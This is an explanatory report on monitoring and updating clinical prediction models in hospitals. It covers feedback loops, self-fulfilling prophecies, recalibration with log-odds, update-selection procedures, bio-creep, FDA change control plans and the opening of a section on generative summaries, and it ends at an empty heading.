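Some causes of failure become clear only when many failures are analysed together. At the Mayo Clinic, an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing on certain scans, and specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch. The typical time to complete a case rose from 19 minutes to 44. Staff reported the failures one by one, and each looked different. During an annual review, the team analysed them together and found that many came from a new type of CT scanner. But the algorithm worked on other scans from the same scanners, and further comparison showed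 that the failures came from very large images and very thin slices. The team stopped sending such scans to the algorithm and began to develop a new model for them.

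## What if using the model changes the outcomes?

In a hospital's records, an alert that helps prevent deterioration can look like one that has stopped working. Suppose nurses act on the hypothetical ward alert, and their care prevents deterioration in 240 (60%) of the 400 patients it correctly flags. Those 240 recover on the ward, and the records list them as stable. The other 160 still deteriorate, as do the 100 patients the alert missed.

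| | Staff do not see the alerts | Staff act on the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 400 | 160 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 100 | 100 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | about 62% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | about 30% | about 12% |

The model has not changed. If the hospital withdrew the alert because of these figures, 240 more patients in every 10,000 would deteriorate. Feng and colleagues point out that a more effective system appears to degrade faster. For example, if better care prevented 90% of deteriorations among flagged patients, apparent sensitivity would fall to 29%.

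The number of missed cases stays at 100, so a control chart of missed cases per admission would show no change. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) prove in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that using a model does not change the risk among unflagged patients if the model influences care only through its alerts. If apparent sensitivity falls while missed cases hold steady, a hospital has some reason to suspect that its response to the alerts is working, although milder illness among flagged patients would produce the same pattern.

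In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it alters what it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast would change the economy it described.

Developers ordinarily train a model θ to minimize its average error on data from a fixed source, D. In performative prediction, the source is D(θ) because the data depend on which model is in use. A developer can therefore reduce the error either by predicting existing outcomes better or by changing the outcomes to fit the predictions, and in medicine the second way can kill patients.

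### Predictions that make themselves true

A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which can cause the default (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026, *When Predictions Shape Reality*). In hospitals, the clearest case is the treatment of coma patients. Doctors who expect a poor outcome may withdraw life support, after which the patient dies (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021, *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*). The death seems to confirm the prediction, but nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered. This obstacle to learning remains even if the patient would have died anyway, according to *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*.

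Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a model can harm patients and still appear accurate. In their hypothetical example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. To reduce overtreatment, it decides to treat only those with the longest predicted survival. The model bases its predictions on tumour growth rate, and patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

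Suppose 500 patients have slow-growing tumours and 500 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 300 of the first group and 200 of the second survive for six months, and the model's AUROC is 0.60. If the second group doesn't get radiotherapy, only 100 of them survive that long, so 100 more patients die. The AUROC rises to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

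In this setting, when a centre switches from treating everyone to treating only patients with a good outlook, the AUROC cannot fall if the mix of patients stays the same and the treatment harms neither patients with a good outlook nor those with a poor one. The new policy is harmful if the treatment was helping the patients who no longer get it. None of these conditions concerns the model's earlier accuracy, so even an excellent external validation cannot rule out the harm.

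The meaning of a change in the AUROC depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now.

| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Only patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
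| Everyone | Only patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |

The ward alert resembles the third row, since the extra care goes only to patients at high risk. If we treat the alert as a yes-or-no prediction, its AUROC falls from 0.85 to about 0.75, and patients benefit. But a hospital can't look up its own result in the table, because the proof covers a model with a single yes-or-no input and assumes that the patients stay the same. On a real ward, drift could also lower the AUROC.

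Calibration is no better as a sign of success. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it has not improved treatment decisions. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients whose outcomes the treatment doesn't affect. On the ward, flagged patients have an average predicted risk of 30%, but about 12% of them deteriorate with the alert in use. If the patients were the same and 30% still deteriorated, the alerts would not be helping.

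### Models that learn from altered outcomes

The errors can grow if developers retrain a model on outcomes it has influenced. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital withholds ECMO from this patient and others like them, and they die. After retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance. ECMO may have improved enough to save such patients, but the hospital's data will never show it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a stable state to an echo chamber, because the data a model produces give no reason to change it.

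Retraining can also undo the benefit of an alert. Suppose a group of ward patients has a 10% risk of deterioration, and care after an alert reduces it to 4%. A model retrained on these records would put the group below the 5% alert threshold. The alerts and the extra care they prompt would stop, and the risk would return to 10%.

Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated such effects in three scenarios, using data from 130,000 critical care admissions in two US health systems. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises the scenarios.

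| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining |
| A hospital uses a kidney injury model, then builds a model that predicts death | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| A hospital introduces both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

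The second scenario matters even to a hospital that never retrains its models, because the effects of using an old model can carry over into a new one. University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* concludes that hospitals need to record which patients a prediction has affected. Scotland's health service faced this problem when researchers were developing version 4 of its national tool. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, family doctors could already see scores from version 3 and might have acted on them.

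The effect may be much smaller for a typical alert. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) examines CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration on medical wards at a Toronto hospital since 2020. The researchers used staff surveys and chart reviews for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented deterioration, then simulated retraining. The simulation closest to CHARTwatch's real performance assumed that 10% of alerts prevented deterioration, far below the 60% in the ward example. The AUROC changed by less than 2% at each retraining, but the changes accumulated.

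Colacci and colleagues also found that it may help to leave out patients who had an alert and did not deteriorate, since the alert may have saved them. On the ward, however, this would remove 1,190 of the 1,350 flagged patients, leaving only the 160 who deteriorated. A model trained only on their records would greatly overestimate the risk of similar patients. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests instead giving less weight to outcomes the model influenced, but this still leaves the model less to learn from.

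### Withholding alerts at random

The most direct way to measure a model's accuracy is to keep calculating scores for everyone but hide them for a random sample of patients. Nobody acts on the hidden scores, so comparing them with those patients' outcomes shows how well the model predicts. Feng and colleagues consider this the best approach statistically.

Hiding some patients' scores to measure sensitivity is slow, and it harms patients if the alert works. If the ward hides the scores of one patient in ten, it will take 22 months to collect the 109 deteriorating patients needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. If sensitivity is still 80%, the alert would have flagged 87 of those patients, and care would have prevented 52 of them from deteriorating. If alerts prevent only 10% of deteriorations, as in the CHARTwatch simulation, care would have prevented about nine.

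Ansari and colleagues object that once staff have built an alert into their routine, withholding it may put patients at risk or unfairly leave them with less care. The screen should at least say that the score is hidden, as with patients the alert does not cover, so that nurses don't take the lack of an alert as a good sign.

The reply is that perhaps nobody knows whether the alert helps. The two earlier trials that withheld deterioration alerts found no benefit from showing them. If the benefit is unknown, patients without alerts are not clearly worse off, and they avoid unnecessary interventions. This reply is strong for a new alert that no one has tested in a trial, but much weaker for a system like CONCERN, which was associated with fewer deaths in its trial, unless the hospital has good reason to think its performance has since declined.

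Staff might also learn from the alerts they see and treat other patients differently, which would make the comparison less clear. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* looked for this among patients with acute kidney injury. The alerts' effect did not weaken significantly over time or as clinicians saw more alerts.

### Using patients whose care did not change

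A hospital can avoid withholding anything by studying patients who did not get the extra care. Suppose nurses on the ward answer 90% of alerts promptly, and a late answer has no effect. The other 135 alerts then do not change care, and 40 of those patients deteriorate. Among all patients whose care did not change, the model flagged 40 of the 140 who deteriorated, or 29%. This sensitivity figure is useless because it leaves out most of the patients the model flagged, whom nurses had already helped. Calibration is still informative, because 30% of the 135 patients deteriorated, which matches their average predicted risk.

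*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) describes two conditions under which this comparison can reveal a decline. The first is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. Under the second, nurses may skip alerts for patients who look well, as long as the effect of this selection stays the same over time. For example, if 20% of the skipped patients have always deteriorated, a rise to 30% is still a warning.

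If nurses trust the model enough to respond to every alert, the hospital can't observe what would have happened to high-risk patients without a response. In the team's simulations, excessive trust greatly delayed detection of changes that mainly affected those patients, but not of changes that affected low-risk and high-risk patients equally.

The team also tried the method on past records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea after an operation. They counted patients as treated if they received two or more anti-sickness drugs. The chart began to rise in May 2020 and raised an alarm late that year. Possible causes included new prescribing habits, a different mix of patients and the coronavirus. The team had accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm, so the result is stronger evidence that the method is usable than that the model had declined.

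### Adjusting for treatment

Causal methods estimate what would have happened without the extra care. One method gives more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. Since nurses leave one alert in ten unanswered, each patient with an unanswered alert counts as ten. The 40 of these patients who deteriorated therefore count as 400. Including the 100 patients the model missed brings the total to 500, so the estimated sensitivity is 400 out of 500, or 80%.

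The calculation fails if nurses decide which alerts to answer for reasons that the records do not contain. Suppose they still answer 90% of all alerts but 95% of those for patients who would deteriorate, because these patients look worse. Only 20 such patients then have unanswered alerts, which the calculation counts as 200, and the estimate drops to 67%. The method also requires every kind of patient to have some chance of going untreated, which becomes less likely as staff come to trust the model.

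Randomising treatment removes the problem of hidden reasons for treating some patients and not others, but it doesn't always make a decline in the model's performance quicker to detect. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) simulated a model that predicts readmission to hospital, with a follow-up appointment as the treatment. Randomising the appointments sped up detection when the risk had changed for patients who got one. It slowed detection when the risk had changed for patients who didn't, because ordinary care left more patients without an appointment than randomising did.

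Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the alert prevented and add them back:

sensitivity = 1 − missed cases / (observed cases + prevented cases)

For the ward, this is 1 − 100/(260 + 240), or 80%. The hospital has to estimate the number of prevented cases separately, from how well the treatment works and how much more often staff now give it. If it credits the alert with only 120 prevented cases, the formula gives 74%, and a sound model appears to have gotten worse. In simulations, the method closely recovered the true values. But it only covers models that make a single prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it does not yet work for an alert that recalculates its score all day. It also assumes that care stays the same when the alert is silent, which is false if nurses then watch patients less closely.

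Developers can address treatment earlier, by building a model that predicts a patient's outcome with and without a given treatment. It might have shown the cancer centre that patients with fast-growing tumours would be harmed most by going without treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues note that such a model ideally needs data from randomised trials, and otherwise depends on strong assumptions. Ansari and colleagues warn that just adding treatment as another input can make matters worse. Doctors treat the sickest patients, so the model may associate treatment with higher risk.

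### Judging the alert by what happens to patients

A hospital can also measure whether patients do better when staff use the model, instead of trying to isolate the model's accuracy. On the ward, deteriorations fall from 500 to 260 per 10,000 admissions.

Comparing outcomes before and after a model's launch is easy but unreliable. In the kidney injury trial, 26.8% of the patients without alerts had one of the bad outcomes the researchers counted, compared with 16.8% of similar patients in earlier years. The trial took place during the pandemic, when patients were sicker. Without a control group, the hospitals could have blamed the alerts for a rise that also occurred among patients without alerts.

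Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign whole units or hospitals to use a model or not. These trials can detect both kinds of feedback, because the group using the model would have more deaths if its predictions were self-fulfilling and fewer if its alerts worked. Like other large trials, they would be expensive and slow.

A hospital also cannot tell from outcomes which part of the system has failed. If deteriorations on the ward rise again, the model may have become less accurate, nurses may have stopped responding to its alerts, or the treatment may not suit the current patients. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore want hospitals to measure how consistently staff follow a model's recommendations. If nurses respond to nearly every alert and the model's accuracy seems to fall, the hospital should check whether the alerts are preventing deteriorations before switching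 them off.

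## When and how should a deployed model be updated?

Even when an alert's performance has really declined, the model may not need to change. If night staff have stopped recording breathing rates, the hospital should first try to get them recorded again, because retraining would only adapt the model to the missing measurements. In Toronto, the kidney model regained most of its lost accuracy when the team converted the new images to the old file format.

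If the patients or their care have changed, the hospital and the maker have five options, listed from least to most change.

| Option | What happens | Fault it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | The software raises alerts at a different predicted risk | Too many or too few alerts |
| Recalibrate | The software converts each predicted risk to a corrected one | Risks that are too high, too low or too extreme |
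| Refit | The developer estimates the model's weights again from newer patients, with the same inputs | Inputs that now predict the outcome differently |
| Rebuild | The developer chooses new inputs, a new target or a new type of model | A badly chosen target, or inputs that staff no longer record |
| Withdraw | The hospital switches the model off | A model that does more harm than good |

According to the systematic review *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, recalibration is often enough when the new patients differ little from the original ones, while larger differences may justify refitting. Recalibration could not have fixed the first Epic Sepsis Model because the problem was its definition of sepsis, so Epic had to rebuild it. But rebuilding a model discards what earlier studies established about the old one. Otokiti, Shi and colleagues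 (2025), in *A scoping review of AI/ML algorithm updating practices*, therefore recommend updating an existing model rather than building another, and note that more than 80 models already exist for stroke prognosis alone.

A hospital can withdraw a model temporarily. ACP Internist reports that one hospital temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts early in the pandemic. On the hypothetical ward, if only 200 of 10,000 patients deteriorate instead of 500, the model produces about six false alarms for every correct alert. A hospital that accepts up to 19 false alarms per correct alert should keep the alert, but one that accepts only five should raise the threshold, and withdraw the alert if no threshold brings enough benefit.

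### Recalibrating the ward alert

Suppose the share of patients who deteriorate falls from 5% to 2% and nothing else changes. Patients who deteriorate have the same range of measurements as before, and so do patients who stay stable. The model's predictions are now too high for everyone.

The correction uses log-odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. The hospital subtracts the old log-odds of deterioration from the new:

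ln(0.02/0.98) − ln(0.05/0.95) ≈ −3.89 + 2.94 = −0.95

It then subtracts 0.95 from the log-odds of every prediction. For example, a prediction of 20% has log-odds of −1.39. Subtracting 0.95 gives −2.34, which corresponds to a risk of about 9%.

| Original prediction | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2% |
| 12% | 5% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 50% | 28% |

The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUROC does too. If the hospital keeps its 5% threshold, the alert now sounds only for patients whose original prediction was at least 12%. Raising the threshold from 5% to 12% without recalibrating would produce the same alerts, but a nurse would still see a risk of 20% for a patient whose real risk is 9%.

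Errors of this size occur in practice. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes EuroSCORE, which predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In Great Britain and Ireland, the average predicted risk was 5.6% in 2001, when 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, although the death rate had fallen to 2.8%.

A change in the outcome rate doesn't always call for a correction. In *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method for updating* (2017), Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues applied a model of death after brain injury to a new group of patients. Within six months, 24% of the original group had died, compared with 34% of the new group. The log-odds needed a correction of only −0.01, because the model's inputs already accounted for the higher risk. A hospital should therefore compare outcomes with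 predictions, not with the old outcome rate. In practice, it fits the model's constant to recent patients so that the average predicted risk equals the observed rate.

If predictions are also too extreme or too moderate, the hospital can fit a second number, the slope:

corrected log-odds = *a* + *b* × original log-odds

With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.8, a prediction of 1% becomes 2.5% and a prediction of 90% becomes 85%.

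Recalibration needs some cases, though not many. At the lower rate, the ward has about 20 deteriorating patients a month, so after one month the estimated correction could easily be anywhere from −1.4 to −0.5.

Applying a single correction to every patient can also harm a group whose risk has not changed. Suppose deterioration becomes rarer on the ward as a whole but not in the small group for which the alert already works badly. A patient in that group with a 10% risk would get a corrected prediction of 4%, and the alert would not fire. The hospital should check the calibration of each group before it corrects everyone's predictions. It should also check whether deterioration has become rarer because the alert prevents it.

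### Choosing the smallest sufficient update

Refitting can correct more kinds of error than recalibrating, but a refitted model also learns chance patterns in the new data, which is called overfitting. Overfitting is worse when there are fewer new patients.

Vergouwe and colleagues' procedure starts from the assumption that the model needs no update and requires evidence before each larger change. It uses likelihood ratio tests, which compare how well two versions of the model fit data from the same patients and account for the better fit that a version with more adjustable numbers gets by chance.

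1. Compare the refitted model with the original. If the refitted model does not fit significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare the refitted model with a version that has only a new constant. If the refitted model is not significantly better, adopt the new constant.
3. Otherwise, compare the refitted model with a version that has a new constant and slope. Adopt the refitted model only if it is significantly better than this version too.

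The order of the tests keeps the chance of an unnecessary update at about 5%, or slightly more in small samples. Testing each kind of update separately against the original would raise that chance.

One of the team's examples was a model that identifies prostate cancers unlikely to cause harm. Developers had built it from data on 409 patients, 20% of whom had such a cancer. When the team applied it to 278 men from a screening programme, 49% of whom had such a cancer, its predictions were far too low. All three kinds of update fitted significantly better than the original. A hospital that looked only at the refitted model would probably have adopted it. But after the team corrected for overfitting, that model's calibration slope was 0.86, so its predictions would be too extreme for new patients. With only the first 100 men, the refitted model's slope was 0.76. The procedure stopped at the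 second step and chose a new constant of 2.58, which left the slope at 1.01.

In the brain injury example, which had 822 patients, the procedure chose the refitted model. In smaller samples from the same data, it mostly chose recalibration or no update. The procedure may therefore keep the original model only because there are too few patients to show that an update is needed.

In *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019) developed a similar test that also works for models other than logistic regression, the type Vergouwe and colleagues studied. In simulations, the test generally recommended no update if nothing had changed, a new constant if the outcome rate had changed, and refitting if the relation between inputs and outcome had changed. In two models for US veterans' hospitals, small samples resulted in simpler updates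 than later performance would have justified.

The ward would also struggle to collect enough data to refit its model. Vergouwe and colleagues simulated samples with 5 to 20 outcomes for each weight in the model. At 10 per weight, refitting a model with 97 inputs, the number in eCARTv5, requires at least 970 deteriorating patients. The ward would need more than 19 months to collect them at the original rate and four years at the lower one. A small hospital can usually only recalibrate a model and has to leave refitting to a developer with data from many hospitals.

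Some developers update a model without evidence that the new version is better. *Predicting tigecycline-related adverse events in infected patients* describes two models that predict liver injury and clotting problems caused by an antibiotic. The developers rebuilt both with newer patients included and adopted the new versions, although neither differed significantly from its predecessor (p = 0.243 and p = 0.757). The additional patients may still make the models more stable.

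### On a schedule, after an alarm or continuously

A developer can update a model at fixed intervals, when monitoring raises an alarm, or continuously as new data arrive. Fixed intervals are easy to plan, but they can leave a failing model in use for months or replace one that works. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) reports that predefined schedules have proved inefficient and sometimes detrimental. Its researchers built a system that continuously compares predictions with outcomes and alerts the IT team when performance deteriorates.

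The clearest comparison concerns acute kidney injury after a heart catheter procedure. In *Maintaining a National Acute Kidney Injury Risk Prediction Model*, Davis, Brown and colleagues (2022) used records of 90,295 procedures at US veterans' hospitals from the six years after the model was developed. They compared the number of observed injuries with the number predicted; the ideal ratio is 1.

| Strategy | Updates | Observed/predicted injuries |
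|---|---|---|
| No update | None | 0.75 |
| Annual retraining | 5 retrainings | 0.94 |
| Updates prompted by monitoring | 1 retraining, 2 recalibrations | 1.01 |

Monitoring gave better calibration with fewer updates because it determined both when to update the model and how much to change it. Updating also mattered for patient safety because the health service used the model to judge whether its 18 regions had more kidney injuries than expected. The original model predicted too many injuries, so most regions appeared to do better than expected. Either kind of update revealed that two regions had more injuries than expected, while the other 16 performed as expected.

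More frequent updates improve performance little if the model changes slowly. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed six years of emergency department records. The average AUROC was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three.

A scheduled review need not lead to an update. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* used data on lung transplants to test several strategies, including Vergouwe and colleagues' procedure. When researchers ran that procedure every quarter using only the latest quarter's patients, it left the model unchanged in 12 of 24 reviews, recalibrated it in seven and refitted it in five. When they used two quarters of data, it left the model unchanged 16 times and never refitted it.

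Continuous updating could respond faster still and expose fewer patients to a failing model, but Feng and colleagues note that it was much less common in clinical practice than updating in response to a problem. If a developer retrains a model only on recent patients, it can lose what it learned from earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. On the ward, a model retrained every summer on the previous three months might become worse at predicting how winter flu patients deteriorate. If the developer instead keeps all past data, the model adapts slowly when care changes. Feng and colleagues suggest replaying past records to find out how much old data to keep. They also warn that many methods guarantee good performance only on average over several years, so a model could still perform poorly for some groups of patients or in some months.

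All of these comparisons used past records, so they can show that updating improves predictions but not that it prevents injuries. Combining monitoring with a yearly review seems sensible for the ward, because the control chart could take eight months to detect a moderate decline and might miss a slower one.

### Small losses that add up

An update may correct one fault and slightly worsen something else. For example, a hospital may accept a slightly less sensitive version because it runs faster or needs fewer measurements. Suppose the hospital approves any version whose sensitivity is at most two percentage points below the current version's. Five updates could then lower the alert's sensitivity from 80% to 70%, so that it misses 150 of 500 deteriorating patients instead of 100, even though each update met the rule.

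Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it replaces. Feng and other researchers have studied it in software updates. The simplest remedy is to compare every new version with the original as well as with the current one. If no version may be more than two points worse than the original, five updates can lose at most two points in total, rather than the ten they could lose if each version were allowed to be two points worse than the one before it.

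Chance can cause the same decline. The more updates the hospital tests, the more likely it is to approve a version that is worse than the rule allows. As with monitoring many measures, it needs a stricter limit for each test. Online hypothesis testing sets these limits even when nobody knows in advance how many updates there will be. According to Feng and colleagues, it gives the strongest guarantees of the methods that approve or reject proposed changes, provided the test data represent the patients on whom the hospital will use the model.

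Testing such small margins takes many cases. If the true sensitivity is 80%, the ward needs about 2,500 deteriorating patients, or four years of data, for an 80% chance of showing that a new version is no more than two percentage points below that figure. The hospital can reduce this number by running both versions on the same patients, because only the patients on whom they disagree affect the comparison. If the versions disagree on 5% of deteriorating patients and are equally sensitive, about 770 cases are enough.

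*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) describes a method that requires labels only where the old and new versions of a model disagree, which saves money when labels are expensive. If the versions disagree on 5% of 2,200 X-rays, radiologists have to label 110 images instead of all 2,200.

### Improvements that are not real

A developer who tries many updates on the same test data will eventually find one that looks better by luck. Suppose the ward alert's maker tries 20 new versions, none better than the old one, and chance typically shifts each measured result by about one percentage point. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will appear almost two points better on average. If the maker then releases that version, hospitals will replace a known model for no gain.

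Sunaryono measured how often a model update that appears to be an improvement is not one. In each experiment, a program chose the best of many possible updates on one set of data and accepted it if it scored higher than the current model on the same data. Sunaryono then tested the accepted updates on separate data that had not been used to choose them. An update counted as a false improvement if it scored the same as or worse than the current model on the separate data. On 12 clinical prediction tasks, 20.0% of the accepted updates were false improvements.

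Small gains were the least reliable. Across five collections of clinical and other data, 38% to 64% of accepted updates with a gain of half a percentage point or less were false improvements, compared with 0% to 4% of those with a gain above two points.

As a remedy, Sunaryono proposes BRIDGE, a rule for accepting or rejecting an update using only the labelled cases the developer already has. BRIDGE divides these cases into three parts. In each round, it selects an update using two parts and tests it on the third, so no case is used to test an update it helped select. It then resamples the results 20,000 times to estimate how much the gain could vary by chance. It accepts the update only if the 5th percentile of the resampled gains, a cautious estimate, exceeds a minimum set in advance.

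With BRIDGE, the rate of false improvements on the 12 clinical tasks fell from 20.0% to 0%. On the other collections, rates of 12.5% to 25.6% fell to at most 1.7%. The clinical result is uncertain because the tasks came from only six sources. When Sunaryono calculated the uncertainty by source instead of by task, the reduction could have been due to chance. The tests also used past records, and no hospital has shown that the rule protects patients. A drawback of BRIDGE is that many of the small gains it rejects are real.

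A developer with enough patients can collect new test data for each update. Otherwise it should at least record how many versions it tried, so that others can judge how impressive the best one is.

### New errors for staff who knew the old ones

Staff learn where a model tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge outdated. Suppose a new version of the ward alert raises sensitivity from 80% to 82%. It catches 370 of the 400 patients whom the old version caught, and 40 of the 100 whom the old version missed. It misses 90 patients instead of 100, but the old version would have caught 30 of those 90.

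With the old version, nurses overlooked 60% of the patients it missed, or 60 in every 10,000 admissions. If they still overlook 60% of the 60 patients whom both versions miss, 36 go unnoticed. Nurses have learned to rely on the alert for patients like the 30 whom only the new version misses, and if they overlook 90% of those, another 27 go unnoticed. The total is then 63 deteriorating patients, three more than before, even though the new version is more accurate.

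The developer can measure this problem before release by calculating compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Here it is 370 out of 400, or 92.5%. The developer should compare the versions separately for each group of patients and look for something the 30 new misses have in common. If most of those patients have the same lung disease, the hospital can warn nurses about it before the update, or the developer can change the new version.

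Sunaryono describes methods that keep the current version unless they can certify that a new one is no worse in any of several predefined groups. Such a certificate would not cover a new weakness spread across all the groups, so the hospital also needs to watch how nurses respond in the first weeks after an update.

### Version records and rollback

If injuries rise after an update, investigators need to know which version produced each score. The record should include the model, the threshold, any recalibration and the software that prepares the data, because a change in any of them can alter the alerts. If the hospital recorded only the model's version number for the ward, investigators would not find the −0.95 correction.

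Updates to the surrounding software can be as dangerous as updates to the model. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes an evaluation in which the model's accuracy was retested after changes to its architecture but not after corrections to the code. Skipping the retest saves time, but any change that affects the data, such as a new file format, should prompt at least a short comparison of old and new outputs on the same patients.

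To roll back to an earlier version, the hospital has to keep that version working and decide beforehand who can restore it and what result would prompt them to do so. It can run the new version silently beside the old one, then introduce it on one ward before the others.

Rolling back an update does not always restore safety. If the hospital updated the alert because the old version was failing, that version will still fail. It may also be unable to read the current data. In either case, the hospital needs the same plan it would use for an outage.

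### Changes that a regulator authorises in advance

Medical device makers usually need the regulator's permission for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022, Feng and colleagues described the FDA's policy as requiring makers to leave algorithms unmodified after approval, which prevented harmful updates but also let the models' performance decline. That December, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists future changes to a device and how the maker will test each one. The maker submits the plan with the device and, once it is authorised, can make the listed changes without a new submission.

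The FDA's August 2025 guidance for AI-enabled devices, which replaced a December 2024 version, recommends that a plan have three parts. For the ward alert, they could look like this.

| Part | What it contains | Ward example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the maker intends to make | Retraining once a year with admissions from more hospitals |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each change | A test on new patients, with at least 80% sensitivity in every group and 90% specificity overall |
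| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all changes together | Retraining could reduce sensitivity in a small group, which the separate test for each group should reveal |

If the retrained alert meets these criteria, the maker can release it under the plan. If not, the maker keeps the old version. Extending the alert from adults to children would need a new submission, because it would change the intended use.

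A plan can limit bio-creep if its criteria are fixed, as they are here. If it only required each version to be nearly as good as the last, small losses could add up over many updates, all of which the FDA would have authorised in advance. A plan is also less useful for unforeseen changes, such as a pandemic that alters which patients come to hospital.

Hospitals have less freedom to update a model than the authorised plan gives its manufacturer. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a 2026 review, warns that local retraining and updates outside the authorised plan may alter liability and require new validation. A hospital that wants to recalibrate a commercial alert should first ask the manufacturer whether the authorisation covers recalibration. Feng and colleagues expect hospitals to adjust models for their own patients, and manufacturers to make larger updates that need data from many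 sites.

### How often models are updated

Few developers publish plans for updates. Otokiti and colleagues reviewed 390 studies of clinical models from March 2020 to December 2021 and found that only 9% mentioned plans or methods for updating. But 98% of the models were still in the research phase, so the figure is weak evidence about products in use today. It does show that most developers had not considered maintenance while designing their models, when it would have been easiest to decide which data to keep.

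Updates are much more common among products on the market. Sebin and Sebin cite a 2026 analysis of radiology AI devices authorised by the FDA, in which 44.9% had received software version updates. The figure doesn't separate updates that changed the model from those that only corrected the software around it. The other 55.1% did not necessarily need an update, since some may be new or still work well. The analysis also found links between software defects, recalls and reports of adverse events. However, version records are often not connected to adverse event records, and when they aren't, nobody can tell whether an update made a device safer.

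## What is different about generative models?

The ward alert gives each patient a number, and within 24 hours the hospital knows whether the patient deteriorated. A generative model instead produces content, usually text. Large language models, the most common kind, write visit notes, summarise records and suggest treatments. Suppose the hypothetical ward adds a language model that writes a half-page summary of the patient's record whenever the alert sounds, for the response team to read on the way to the bedside. It would write 1,350 summaries per 10,000 admissions, one for each alert.

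### Why the usual tests fall short

Sensitivity and specificity require a right answer for each patient. Two doctors would summarise the same record differently, and both summaries could be good. To find out whether the model's summary is safe, a clinician has to compare it with the record, which takes far longer than looking up who went to intensive care. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) notes that one company's software drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week, far more than clinicians can check.

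A generated summary of a patient's record can be dangerous even if every sentence in it is true. If it leaves out a penicillin allergy, the team may give the patient penicillin. Readers can question a false statement they see in the summary, but they have to go back to the record to find an omission.

A language model can also produce different summaries of the same record, because it builds text piece by piece and usually picks each piece at random from the likely ones. Developers can make the choice more predictable, but one test per record is still not enough. If the model omits the allergy in one of every ten summaries of a certain record, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the fault. Ten tests have a 65% chance of revealing it, and 30 tests have a 96% chance.

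The alert does one task, which its maker can test thoroughly. A model that summarises records can also answer a nurse's question about a dose. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, argue that methods designed for a single task are inadequate for hundreds or thousands. The team, mostly Google employees, recommends selecting a tool's most important uses and testing accuracy, safety and usefulness in each. When someone checks symptoms, for example, the main danger is that the model fails to mention a sign that needs urgent care. This makes testing manageable, but uses that were not selected remain untested, and people's questions change as they get used to a tool.

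### Grading errors by what they could do to a patient

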